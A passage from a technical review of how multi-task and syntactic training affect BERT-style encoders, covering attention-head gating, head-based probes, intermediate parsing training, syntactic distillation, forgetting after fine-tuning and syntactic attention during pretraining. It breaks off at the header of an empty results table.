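The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A separate a is learned for each head, and β controls how sharply the gate switches. The second line stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips it back, so the gate can close completely. With β = 2/3 and u = 0.5, a head with a = 0 gets a gate of 0.5. At a = 3 the gate is exactly 1, and at a = −3 it is exactly 0. Between these extremes, the gate changes smoothly with a, so ordinary training can adjust a along with the other weights. After training, the researcher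 removes the randomness and deletes the heads whose gates are closed.

About half of the heads were enough. He and Choi also found that most tasks kept a common set of heads, and they took this overlap as the main evidence of competition.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If each of five tasks kept 72 of the 144 heads at random, then on average any two tasks would share 36 heads, 72 heads would be kept by at least three tasks, and about 4.5 would be kept by all five. Only overlap above these numbers is evidence of a special set of heads.

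The gates also cannot show that a task requires the particular heads it keeps. If two heads serve the same function, the penalty favours closing one of them, and which one closes may depend on the random seed. Two runs on the same task could then keep different heads, so it is useful to compare the overlap between tasks with the overlap between repeated runs on one task.

### Probes without a classifier

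The overlap does not show what the heads do, so He and Choi scored single heads before and after training, using probes with no weights of their own. For attention, they followed *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) and treated the word a head attends to most as its prediction. If a head's largest attention weight from "apple" in "John ate the apple" is on "ate", the head has correctly predicted the governing word of "apple". A researcher repeats this for every word with a given grammatical relation and reports the head with the highest accuracy.

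This removes the problem Hewitt and Liang raised, since there is no classifier to memorise the labels. However, the labels still determine which head the researcher reports. Choosing one of 144 heads for each label uses about 7 bits of information, far less than training a classifier with thousands of weights, but it can still inflate scores for rare labels. For example, if a label occurs 100 times and each head independently has a 20 percent chance of being right each time, the best of the 144 would score about 30 percent.

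For common labels, the main danger is that some head follows a simple positional rule. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked for heads that link verbs to their subjects, but the candidates it found were hard to distinguish from heads attending to the previous or next word, since related words are often neighbours in English. However, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, describes two studies that found heads attending to objects more often than a positional rule would.

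Before any fine-tuning on the five tasks, one attention head in BERT already found the root of a sentence, such as "ate", with 96.25 percent accuracy. The best head scored 96.28 percent after training on parsing alone and 95.18 percent after training on all five tasks. Parsing labels hardly improved the score, so on this measure supervision did not create the ability.

It is less clear that the head identifies roots. A root has no governing word in the sentence, so He and Choi's parser links it to BERT's special start token. *What Does BERT Look At?* found that many heads in BERT's early layers attend to this token whatever the sentence, and the head that scored 96.25 percent was in layer 2 or 3. If the probe tests only roots, a head that attends to the start token from every word would score 100 percent without distinguishing roots from other words. He and Choi give no baseline for this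 label. Counting how often the same head attends to the start token from non-roots would show whether it makes that distinction.

Another result shows that the best head's accuracy can fall sharply with little loss on the task itself. For singular common nouns such as "apple", the best head scored 91.44 percent after training on tagging alone and 54.75 percent after training on all five tasks, but the network's overall tagging accuracy fell by only 0.07 points. The tagging decoder must have been getting the information from several heads together or from other parts of the network.

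### Do shared heads mean competition?

In *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, He and Choi propose that some attention heads are "naturally talented for many tasks", but that joint training cannot fit them well to all of those tasks at once. They named the hypothesis after stem cells, which can develop into many types of cell.

Two tasks could compete for the same attention head, because its weights from one word must sum to 1. Suppose that attention from "apple" to "ate" helps a parser, while attention from "apple" to "the" helps a phrase finder. An untuned head might put half of its attention on each, making both relations readable. If each task's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the weight on its useful word, both losses are 1 bit. Training for parsing alone could bring the parsing loss close to zero by moving nearly all the weight to "ate". Training for both cannot bring the combined loss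 below 2 bits, because any shift from the even split that lowers one loss raises the other by at least as much.

Joint training can reveal interference between linguistic properties that separate probes cannot detect. Because the encoder is frozen during probing, a parsing probe and a phrase probe can both succeed without affecting each other. Two properties that are both readable in a network can still interfere when a researcher trains the network to express both more strongly.

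In a real network, another head could take over one of the two tasks. Competition therefore requires more than a shared head: the tasks must push its weights in conflicting directions, and the rest of the network must fail to compensate. The direction of the push can be measured. If G₁ and G₂ are the gradients of two task losses with respect to a head's weights, a small training step of size η on task 1 changes the loss of task 2 by about

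−η G₁ · G₂

When the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and both losses fall. When they conflict, the step for task 1 raises the loss of task 2. A gate can stay open for both tasks in either case.

Small networks trained on artificial tasks can share attention heads between tasks with little loss in performance. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained transformers to solve several regression problems and found that, with enough heads, each problem got its own pair. With fewer heads, some handled several problems, and the network still performed almost as well as separate solutions. *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (2022) switched off individual heads in a network that had learned several artificial tasks. In its best model, heads usually contributed to more than one task. Parsing natural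 sentences is much harder than either set of problems, so sharing could still hurt performance in BERT.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on larger networks in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*. They trained one BERT on five language-understanding tasks, rather than on parsing and tagging, and estimated each attention head's importance to a task from how strongly the loss responded to a small change in the head's output. They then removed the 30 percent of heads that mattered most to each task.

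Accuracy on entailment was 83.91 percent with all heads. Removing the heads most important for entailment lowered it to 58.23 percent, removing those most important for a question-answering task lowered it to 59.29 percent, and removing those most important for a sentiment task lowered it to 69.50 percent. Removing 30 percent of heads at random lowered it only to 80.68 percent. Entailment and question answering therefore relied on largely the same heads. But performance on each of the five tasks fell most when its own important heads were removed, so joint training had produced some specialisation.

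Li and colleagues measure specialisation as a task's relative performance without the other tasks' important heads, minus its relative performance without its own important heads. The average over the five tasks was 7.3 percentage points, below their 10-point threshold for distinct specialisation, although some pairs of tasks passed it. Specialisation was weaker between similar tasks and mostly weak when they froze the encoder and trained only the output layers. BERT's heads may therefore start with broadly useful abilities and specialise during training. This fits part of He and Choi's account, but fits less well with the idea that joint training prevents useful specialisation.

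Li and colleagues also changed how much the tasks shared. In the last part of training, they limited each task's updates to the attention heads most important to it and the weights outside the attention heads. This raised BERT's average development score on a group of language-understanding tasks from 82.64 to 83.41. Restricting each task to randomly chosen heads gave 82.71, so most of the gain came from choosing the right heads.

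Scores recovered most clearly on judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. The larger BERT scored 60.5 on this task when trained on it alone, 56.8 in ordinary joint training and 60.0 with the restricted updates. This is better evidence of competition than an overlap map, because Li and colleagues reduced the shared updates and most of the drop in score disappeared. Sharing clearly helped on another task in the same collection, a small entailment dataset with 2,490 training examples. The smaller BERT scored 66.4 when trained on it alone and 76.0 in ordinary joint training.

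A similar intervention on He and Choi's five tasks would test their hypothesis directly. Each task would get its own trainable copy of the heads that most tasks keep, with everything else shared. A control would instead copy the same number of random heads. If only copying the commonly kept heads recovered the single-task scores, competition for those heads would be a good explanation. If neither version recovered them, the cause might be the balance of the losses or conflict elsewhere in the encoder.

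### Separate encoders for one harder task

Another way to avoid conflicting updates is to train one encoder per task and combine their outputs. Anikina, Binder and colleagues (2025) did this for coreference resolution in *Reverse Probing*. They reversed the usual direction of probing by taking encoders trained mostly on simpler tasks and testing how useful their vectors were for a more complex one.

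They started with copies of BERT fine-tuned separately on paraphrase detection, named entity recognition, question answering and relation extraction (finding facts such as who works for which company). They froze all of these encoders and trained new coreference layers on their vectors. To combine k encoders, they either averaged the vectors for each word or used a weighted sum:

E = Σ_i α_i H_i

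H_i is the word's vector from encoder i, and the weights α_i come from a small attention layer trained with the coreference layers. The table gives F1 on validation data for one encoder at a time, averaged over three runs, with the selected layer in brackets.

| Earlier fine-tuning | Last layer | Best layer | Best layer with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.95 | 66.40 (10) | 68.19 |
| Paraphrase detection | 61.16 | 66.26 (9) | 67.27 |
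| Relation extraction | 52.27 | 62.40 (9) | 63.73 |
| Question answering | 50.79 | 64.77 (8) | 66.47 |
| Named entity recognition | 35.63 | 61.76 (6) | 64.31 |
| Coreference | 73.75 | 73.75 (12) | 73.60 |

Every encoder fine-tuned on another task did worse on coreference at its last layer than plain BERT. Named entity training hurt performance most, although finding names should help a system decide which expressions refer to the same person. Much of the useful information remained in lower layers, since taking the vectors from layer 6 raised the score by 26 points. An encoder fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging gave such poor vectors that the coreference layers learned almost nothing. Training on one task can therefore make information for another harder to read, even when the two are never trained together.

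Anikina and colleagues attribute the success of paraphrase detection to its focus on similarity of meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that fine-tuning changed BERT very little, since the paraphrase dataset has only 3,668 training pairs by Li and colleagues' count. At their best layers, the paraphrase encoder and plain BERT were only 0.14 points apart. Fine-tuning the other encoders on equally small datasets would help separate the effect of the task from that of the amount of training.

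The best combination, which used the paraphrase, named entity and question-answering encoders, reached 69.56. Plain BERT reached 69.07, with a standard deviation of 1.15 between runs, when the attention layer could use BERT's last six layers. Together, the three specialised encoders were barely better than one general encoder with access to more of its layers, and both results were about 4 points below the encoder fine-tuned on coreference.

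Some of the apparent gains from combining encoders also came from the extra trainable weights in the attention layer. Adding that layer to the named entity encoder alone raised its last-layer score from 35.63 to 55.30. Separate training prevents one task from overwriting another's weights, but Anikina and colleagues did not train a single encoder jointly on the same source tasks, so their results don't show whether separate training is better for coreference than joint training.

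## Dependency parsing as a training stage before language understanding

In the coreference experiments by Anikina and colleagues, fine-tuning BERT on one task made information for another harder to read. In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) tested whether training on one task can instead help with a later one. They trained pretrained encoders to parse, then fine-tuned them on tasks that depend on meaning. BERT and its successors did well on such tasks without an explicit parse, which researchers had long assumed a system needs to understand a sentence.

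Training on dependency parsing before language understanding is a form of intermediate training, in which a pretrained network learns one labelled task before fine-tuning on the task of interest. Glavaš and Vulić compared each parsing-trained encoder with a copy fine-tuned directly on the final task. They discarded the parser's output layer between the two stages, so parsing could help only by changing the encoder.

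### A parser without hidden layers

If a word consists of several tokens, the parser first averages their vectors. It then scores every possible pair of dependent and governing word with a biaffine formula:

Y_arc = X W_arc X′ᵀ + B_arc

The matrix X has one row per word, and X′ has the same rows plus one for BERT's start token, which stands for the root. To score "apple" as a dependent of "ate", the formula multiplies every number in the vector for "apple" by every number in the vector for "ate", weights each product by a learned value in W_arc, sums the results and adds a bias from B_arc. Strubell and colleagues used a similar product in their parse head.

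In "John ate the apple", the candidate heads for "apple" are the start token and the four words. If "ate" scores 3 and the other four candidates score 0, a softmax gives "ate" a probability of e³ / (e³ + 4), or 83 percent. Training raises the probability of the correct head. A second formula of the same form, with a separate matrix for each grammatical relation, predicts the relation. The parser picks the highest-scoring head for each word, which usually produces a tree but does not guarantee one.

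Other biaffine parsers put small feed-forward networks between the encoder and the formula. Glavaš and Vulić left these out because the extra layers could learn part of the parsing task, so the encoder would learn less syntax. A simple probe also limits what the classifier learns, but here the encoder is trainable, so it learns more of the task instead.

The parser is shallow but has many weights. With 768-dimensional vectors, W_arc has about 590,000, and labeling 40 relations would take another 24 million. UAS, which ignores relation names, is therefore the better indication of how much the encoder contributes.

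### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the encoder, so learning to parse could overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining. To check whether this affected the results, Glavaš and Vulić also trained versions with adapters, small networks inserted into each transformer layer. An adapter changes a vector h to

h + W₂ GELU(W₁h)

W₁ compresses the 768 numbers to 64, GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result back to 768. Each of the 12 layers gets two adapters, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. The 24 adapters have about 2.4 million weights in total. Parsing training changes only the adapters and the parser.

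*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trains T5, another pretrained transformer, to predict the results of syntactic transformations without seeing the parse tree. It uses a different safeguard, which is to continue T5's original training on filling in missing text at the same time.

The table gives UAS for each encoder and language.

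| Encoder | Training | English | German | French | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Full | 91.9 | – | – | – | – |
| BERT | Adapters | 90.1 | – | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa | Full | 93.0 | – | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa | Adapters | 91.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Multilingual BERT | Full | 91.5 | 76.3 | 94.1 | 75.5 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | Adapters | 89.6 | 75.1 | 92.8 | 66.4 | 81.0 |
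| XLM-RoBERTa | Full | 93.1 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Adapters | 91.4 | 88.3 | 93.1 | 72.1 | 73.8 |

Most of these scores are close to those of the best parsers at the time, so any lack of benefit later cannot be because the models failed to learn parsing. The main exception is multilingual BERT in German, where an earlier parser built on the same encoder reached 87.8, and Glavaš and Vulić could not explain the gap. Adapters lowered scores by 1.1 to 1.9 points in English, German and French, which had more than 12,000 training sentences each, and by 5.2 to 9.1 points in Turkish and Chinese, which had fewer than 4,000.

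### Small and inconsistent effects in English

After training the English encoders on parsing, Glavaš and Vulić fine-tuned them on three tasks. The entailment task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The paraphrase task uses PAWS, a dataset that includes sentence pairs with similar words but different meanings. The third task, SocialIQA, is to choose among three answers to a question about a social situation.

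They also tested the entailment models on HANS, a set of examples that penalises shallow heuristics. A model that judges entailment by shared words might wrongly conclude that "The pilot behind the nurses laughed" entails "The nurses laughed". A parse would show that "pilot" is the subject of "laughed". Random guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Encoder | Parsing stage | Entailment | Paraphrase | SocialIQA | HANS |
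|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 84.1 | 92.4 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| BERT | Full | 84.4 | 91.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| BERT | Adapters | 84.1 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa | None | 88.4 | 94.7 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa | Full | 87.7 | 94.9 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa | Adapters | 87.9 | 94.7 | 67.3 | 66.3 |

The largest gain was BERT's 3.4 points on HANS, where syntax should help most. On the other datasets, no score rose by more than 0.3 points, and BERT's score on SocialIQA fell by about 2 points. RoBERTa did not benefit, and Glavaš and Vulić suggest that it had already learned the relevant syntax from its longer pretraining on more text.

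Under that explanation, RoBERTa's HANS score should not have changed, but full parsing training lowered it by 2.9 points, almost as much as it raised BERT's. BERT with adapters reached a UAS of 90.1 but gained nothing on HANS. Glavaš and Vulić report single scores without the variation between training runs, so changes of about 3 points in opposite directions are weak evidence that parsing helps or hurts.

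### Parse trees or more text

The multilingual experiments tested transfer to languages without labelled data for the final task. For Turkish, Glavaš and Vulić trained an encoder to parse Turkish sentences, fine-tuned it on the final task in English, then tested it on that task in Turkish. If parsing taught the encoder Turkish sentence structure, that knowledge might help it transfer what it had learned about the task from English to Turkish.

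Multilingual BERT improved in some cases. Its Turkish score on XCOPA, which involves choosing the more likely of two causes or results of an event, rose from 52.0 to 57.4 percent after full parsing training, but fell to 50.4 with adapters. Its entailment scores changed by −1.5 to +1.1 points across the four languages. XLM-RoBERTa, which had a larger vocabulary and more pretraining text in each language, benefited less. Its paraphrase scores fell in German, French and Chinese with both training methods.

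Parsing training also exposes an encoder to more text in the target language. To separate the effect of the trees from that of the text, Glavaš and Vulić took four cases in which parsing had helped multilingual BERT and replaced parsing with BERT's original word-prediction task on the same sentences.

| Intermediate training | Paraphrase, French | Paraphrase, Chinese | XCOPA, Turkish | XCOPA, Chinese |
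|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Parsing | 87.1 | 78.7 | 57.4 | 65.4 |
| Word prediction | 86.8 | 78.6 | 56.4 | 63.2 |

Word prediction produced a gain 48 percent as large as parsing's on Chinese XCOPA and 63 to 96 percent as large in the other three cases. Parsing's remaining advantage was 0.1 to 2.2 points. This may be an overestimate, because the cases were chosen for parsing's strong results, and some of its best scores probably involved luck.

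The control shows that most of these gains did not require syntactic labels. The encoder may still have gained syntactic knowledge, because predicting hidden words also rewards knowledge of grammar. Glavaš and Vulić did not run this control for BERT's gain on HANS, so that gain could also come from exposure to the English treebank's sentences.

### Which layers changed

To see what parsing training did inside the encoder, Glavaš and Vulić compared its layers before and after training, using sentences from the treebanks' test sets. They averaged the vectors of the word pieces in each sentence, and calculated linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for each layer:

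CKA(X₁, X₂) = ‖X₂ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₁ᵀX₁‖ ‖X₂ᵀX₂‖)

Here X₁ and X₂ come from the two versions of the encoder. Each has one row per sentence, and the average of each column has been subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities between sentences matches across the two versions.

Suppose a layer represents each of three sentences with a single number. If the numbers change from (1, 0, −1) to (2, 0, −2), only the scale has changed and CKA is 1. If they change to (1, −1, 0) instead, CKA is 0.25. Rotating a layer's vectors also leaves CKA unchanged, which is useful because the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning.

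In the English encoders, most scores for layers 1 to 7 were 0.9 or higher, and the upper layers changed most. Parsing training changed BERT's upper layers about as much as entailment training did, but in a different way. It changed them more than word prediction on the same sentences did, and it changed BERT more than RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning and adapters produced similar representations. Parsing training generally changed the encoders more in the other languages than in English, especially XLM-RoBERTa.

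Glavaš and Vulić assume that more new knowledge produces a larger change in the encoder, so they conclude that the lower layers already contained much of the syntax in the treebanks and that parsing supplied a different kind of knowledge than entailment requires. However, a large change can also come from rearranging existing information to suit a new output layer. The parser takes word vectors as input, while the entailment classifier takes only the vector of the start token, so the two tasks would probably change the encoder differently even if they required the same knowledge.

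Averaging each sentence's vectors is also a problem, because changes to different word vectors can cancel out. A high CKA score therefore does not rule out substantial changes to individual word vectors, and a parser needs those vectors to distinguish the words in a sentence.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) avoided this averaging by using representational similarity analysis. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens, before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the representations from around layer 5 of 12 upwards, while entailment and question answering mainly changed the top layers. Parsing therefore seems to change the encoder at lower layers than the sentence averages suggest.

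### Teaching syntax through word predictions

Syntactic training had clearer benefits in another experiment, which introduced it during pretraining and tested different tasks. In *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020) used knowledge distillation, training BERT to imitate the word predictions of another network, a recurrent neural network grammar. This kind of grammar is a language model that builds a phrase-structure tree as it generates a sentence. When it completes a phrase such as "the apple", it combines the parts into one vector.

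The grammar reads in one direction, but BERT uses words on both sides. In "The dogs by the window ___ the cat", the words on the left make "bark" plausible, while "the cat" on the right rules it out. Kuncoro and colleagues trained one grammar to read from left to right and another from right to left. They then combined their predictions for each candidate word w:

teacher(w) ∝ p(w | left) × p(w | right) / q(w)

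The proportionality sign means they rescaled the results to sum to 1. The term q(w) is the word's overall frequency, and dividing by it stops common words from counting twice.

BERT's training target gave half the weight to the combined grammars' predictions and half to the actual word. If the missing word was "chase", and the grammars gave "chase" a probability of 0.3 and "fight" 0.2, the targets were 0.65 and 0.10. BERT learned from word probabilities informed by syntax without having to produce a tree.

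The test results below compare BERT with and without distillation. The supertag result comes from a linear probe on a frozen encoder, and the others come from fine-tuned models. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, most of which require one label per sentence or sentence pair.

| Task | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-structure parsing (F1) | 95.35 | 95.70 |
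| Dependency parsing (UAS) | 96.79 | 96.86 |
| Semantic role labelling (F1) | 86.08 | 86.39 |
| Coreference (F1) | 72.71 | 73.69 |
| Supertag probe (accuracy) | 93.88 | 95.20 |
| GLUE: grammatical acceptability | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| GLUE: average of seven other tasks | 84.2 | 83.5 |

Distillation improved every task with structured output, including role labelling and coreference, which are not purely syntactic. The probe's selectivity also rose, from 23.15 to 26.07, so a greater ability to memorise words does not explain its higher accuracy. On GLUE, only grammatical acceptability improved, and the overall average fell slightly, from 80.3 to 80.0.

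To check that the benefit came from syntax and not from distillation itself, Kuncoro and colleagues trained another BERT to imitate LSTMs that did not use trees. These LSTMs had about as many weights as the grammars and learned from the same sentences. On the validation data, this BERT mostly did worse than BERT without distillation. On coreference, for example, it scored 69.27 against 72.53.

This control is imperfect because the grammars used trees from a parser that had already read the whole sentence. The trees could therefore contain hints about words the grammars had not yet reached, while the LSTMs had no such hints. Some of the benefit could be due to this extra information, though it still came from the trees.

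Kuncoro and colleagues suggest that most GLUE tasks depend more on word meaning than syntax. They also suggest that the grammars taught BERT slightly poorer word meanings because they were trained on only 3 percent of BERT's training sentences. The LSTMs were trained on equally few sentences, so testing the LSTM-taught BERT on GLUE would help to check the second explanation, but the paper reports that model's results only on the structured tasks.

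The gains were larger when labelled data was scarce. With 5 percent of the usual training data, distillation raised the validation score for role labelling from 79.9 to 80.6. Glavaš and Vulić did not test role labelling or smaller training sets for their final tasks, so parsing training might still help in those conditions.

Tziafas, Kogkalidis and colleagues (2021) added supertagging to the pretraining objective of a Dutch BERT model in *Improving BERT Pretraining with Syntactic Supervision*. The model performed about as well as established models, although its corpus was roughly a tenth of the usual size. Other researchers have added parse trees to models that generate text, and *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) reports that this helps syntactic generalisation when training data is limited.

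### Did the encoder already know enough syntax?

Parsing training might have helped so little because the encoders had already learned the useful syntax from raw text. Merchant and colleagues' probes give this some support. A probe that named the relation between two given words scored 95.45 F1 on BERT before parsing training and 0.18 points higher afterwards, which is within the normal variation between runs. But this task is much easier than finding a word's governor among all the words in a sentence. Kabra and colleagues' small parser did much worse on frozen vectors than with a trainable encoder. Kuncoro and colleagues' supertag probe also improved after syntactic distillation, so ordinary pretraining had not made all the relevant information equally easy to extract.

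### Do the tasks require a parse?

The encoders may have learned more syntax that fine-tuning on the final tasks did not teach them to use. BERT scores 84.1 on ordinary entailment but 53.3 on HANS, so a model can do well on ordinary entailment without reliably handling sentences where shared words are misleading. If shared words usually predict the right answer in the training data, fine-tuning may do little to make the model use a parse, even if the encoder can provide one. This would explain the null result on entailment and the weak effect on HANS.

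This explanation fits the paraphrase result less well, because PAWS was designed to make word overlap misleading, and BERT still scored 92.4 without being trained on parsing. BERT could have learned to use sentence structure from the paraphrase labels, in which case explicit trees would add little.

Glavaš and Vulić propose that language understanding requires a different kind of structure from the dependency trees in the treebanks. Comparing several kinds of syntactic label as intermediate tasks would test this. Another test would fine-tune the parsing-trained encoder on entailment examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, so that using syntax would lower the training loss.

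### Did later training erase the parse?

The final fine-tuning could also have undone what the encoders had learned about parsing. The entailment dataset has more than 433,000 sentence pairs, while the English treebank has 12,538 training sentences. The adapters do not rule this out, because they protected pretrained knowledge only during parsing training. Glavaš and Vulić then unfroze the whole encoder and trained it together with the adapters, so the final task could overwrite both the pretrained knowledge and the parsing knowledge.

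Merchant and colleagues found little forgetting when they fine-tuned ordinary BERT on entailment. Probe scores fell by 0.51 points on labelling dependencies and 2.18 on labelling phrases. Using the word vectors below BERT's first layer instead lowered these scores by 15.57 and 24.13 points. But they measured syntax learned in pretraining, and parsing ability learned afterwards might be easier to lose. In their layer comparison, Glavaš and Vulić did not include the encoder that had learned parsing and then entailment.

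A researcher could freeze that encoder and probe it for governing words before and after entailment training. A lower score after training would be evidence that the information had become harder to extract, but not necessarily that it was gone.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues show in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* how the choice of vectors can affect such a result. One of their probes detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, using either the start token's vector or the average of all the token vectors. They tested several encoders before and after fine-tuning on grammatical acceptability or on sentiment (whether a film review is positive or negative). The table gives the average change in accuracy across layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

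| Encoder | Fine-tuning task | Start-token vector | Average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Acceptability | +4.73 | +1.45 |
| BERT | Sentiment | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | Acceptability | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| RoBERTa | Sentiment | −7.22 | −4.87 |

Acceptability training seems to have gathered more information about word order into the start token, which the acceptability classifier uses. The start token's results improved after training but did not significantly exceed those of the average vector from the encoder before fine-tuning, so much of the information was already in the other tokens' vectors. RoBERTa's attention patterns fit this account, since the start token spread its attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers after training.

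Sentiment training lowered both scores, so moving information out of the start token cannot be the full explanation. Mosbach and colleagues also attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned encoders and found that they had become worse at predicting words, especially after sentiment training. This confirms that the vectors changed, but the old output layer could fail because the same information was now arranged differently, so the worse predictions don't show that information was lost. The same is true of a lower score from a linear probe.

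Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, found broader declines. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish English sentences by Italian speakers from those by speakers of one other language, and repeated this for ten languages. Before and after fine-tuning, they used linear probes to predict 68 properties of a sentence, such as its length, its mix of parts of speech and the depth of its parse tree. Scores tended to fall after fine-tuning, mostly in the upper layers.

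The losses were largest when the other language was Spanish, which was also the hardest to distinguish from Italian. In the last layer, the correlation between predicted and actual tree depth fell by 0.056 for Spanish but only 0.014 for Korean. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that BERT stored information about the new task at the expense of general linguistic information.

Their probes used only the start-token vector, so they cannot show whether the other vectors kept information that the start-token vector had lost. Probing the other vectors would help, and so would training the encoder to parse again. If it relearned parsing from far fewer sentences than an ordinary BERT needs, the final fine-tuning had not fully erased what the encoder learned during the parsing stage, even if the probe score had fallen.

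## Promoting and suppressing syntactic attention during pretraining

Glavaš and Vulić taught parsing to encoders that had already finished pretraining, so their results provide little evidence about whether an encoder needs syntactic structure while it first learns to predict words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this by repeatedly pretraining BERT from scratch. In some runs, they added a loss term that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically linked words.

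### Reading a parse from attention weights

Chen and colleagues manipulated a pattern they call syntactic attention structure, in which some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. One head might link verbs to their objects, for example, and another might link nouns to their adjectives. *What Does BERT Look At?* had already found such heads in a fully trained BERT.

To measure the pattern, they treat each attention head's largest weight as its prediction and pick the best head for each relation. This follows He and Choi, except that they count weights in either direction between two words. UAS is the share of words for which the head chosen for their relation finds the governing word. This is more lenient than scoring an ordinary parser, because the annotated relation determines which head makes the prediction.

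Take the sentence "Dogs chase cats", in which both nouns depend on the verb. Suppose a network has only two heads, with these invented attention weights:

| From | Head A: to dogs | to chase | to cats | Head B: to dogs | to chase | to cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| chase | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| cats | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

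Head A's largest weight between "dogs" and "chase" is 0.8, and its largest between "dogs" and "cats" is 0.6, so it correctly predicts "chase" for "dogs". Its largest weight between "cats" and "chase" is only 0.3, so it wrongly predicts "dogs" for "cats". Head B gets "cats" right and "dogs" wrong. If this pattern held across a corpus, the measure would use head A for subjects and head B for objects, and would count both links in this sentence as correct.

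### The extra term in the loss

The training objective adds a score γ for every pair of linked words to BERT's usual word-prediction loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = max_h α_h(i → j) + max_h α_h(j → i)

Here α_h(i → j) is the attention weight from word i to word j in head h, and each maximum covers all 144 heads. In the example, the strongest attention from "dogs" to "chase" is 0.8 (head A), and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3 (also head A), so the link scores 1.1. The link between "chase" and "cats" scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, with both weights from head B. The sum for the sentence is 2.3.

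Training minimises L, so a positive λ penalises attention between linked words and a negative λ rewards it. At λ = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for temporary suppression, the example adds only 0.0023 to the loss. But the full sum runs over a passage of 512 tokens, where 400 links with an average score of 1.15 would add 0.46, a substantial amount next to word-prediction losses of around 2.

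Taking the maximum across heads makes the penalty much more demanding than the reward. The network gets the reward for a link if one head has a large weight in each direction, whatever the other heads do, but it avoids the penalty only if every head keeps its weight low. If head A stopped attending from "dogs" to "chase", head B's weight of 0.2 would become the maximum, and training would push that down next.

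An automatic parser supplied the links, so the training signal includes some parsing errors. The network has no output layer for trees. The loss doesn't specify which heads should represent the links, whereas Strubell and colleagues assigned parsing to one chosen head.

### A jump in syntactic attention, then in grammar

Chen and colleagues first trained the smaller BERT without the extra term, from three random initialisations. Each step processed 256 passages, or about 131,000 tokens. They analysed the first 300,000 steps because later training was often numerically unstable.

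In all three runs, the word-prediction loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs then rose sharply. To date the two jumps, they looked for the step t at which a measure f accelerated most:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

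If UAS rose by 2 points in the 5,000 steps before t and by 30 points in the 5,000 steps after it, the expression would equal 28. The structure onset is the break in UAS, and the capabilities onset is the break in BLiMP accuracy.

Sudden improvements can be artefacts of a measure that counts answers only as right or wrong. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used the size of the attention weights instead of UAS, and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence instead of accuracy. The jumps also remained when they plotted the results against how far the model's weights had moved instead of the number of steps. Not every kind of minimal pair followed the average, and accuracy on some fell at the structure onset.

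The order also appears in models that read from left to right. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* that UAS jumped after about 512 million tokens in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. In a two-layer GPT-2 that they trained, UAS jumped between 16 and 64 million tokens, and a rise in accuracy followed. But accuracy had already started to climb at about 4 million tokens, so some grammatical preferences came before the jump in syntactic attention.

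*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured attention from the word that decides whether a sentence is grammatical to the earlier word it depends on. Around the time a model began to generalise, this attention increased mainly in a few heads, and the heads differed between grammatical phenomena.

None of these observations shows that syntactic attention causes the grammatical improvement, since something else that the network learns at about the same time could cause both. Rewarding or penalizing syntactic attention during pretraining tests this more directly.

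### Reward and penalty throughout training

The table gives averages over three runs for each kind of training. A lower word-prediction loss is better. GLUE and BLiMP scores are percentages.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 | GLUE, 300,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
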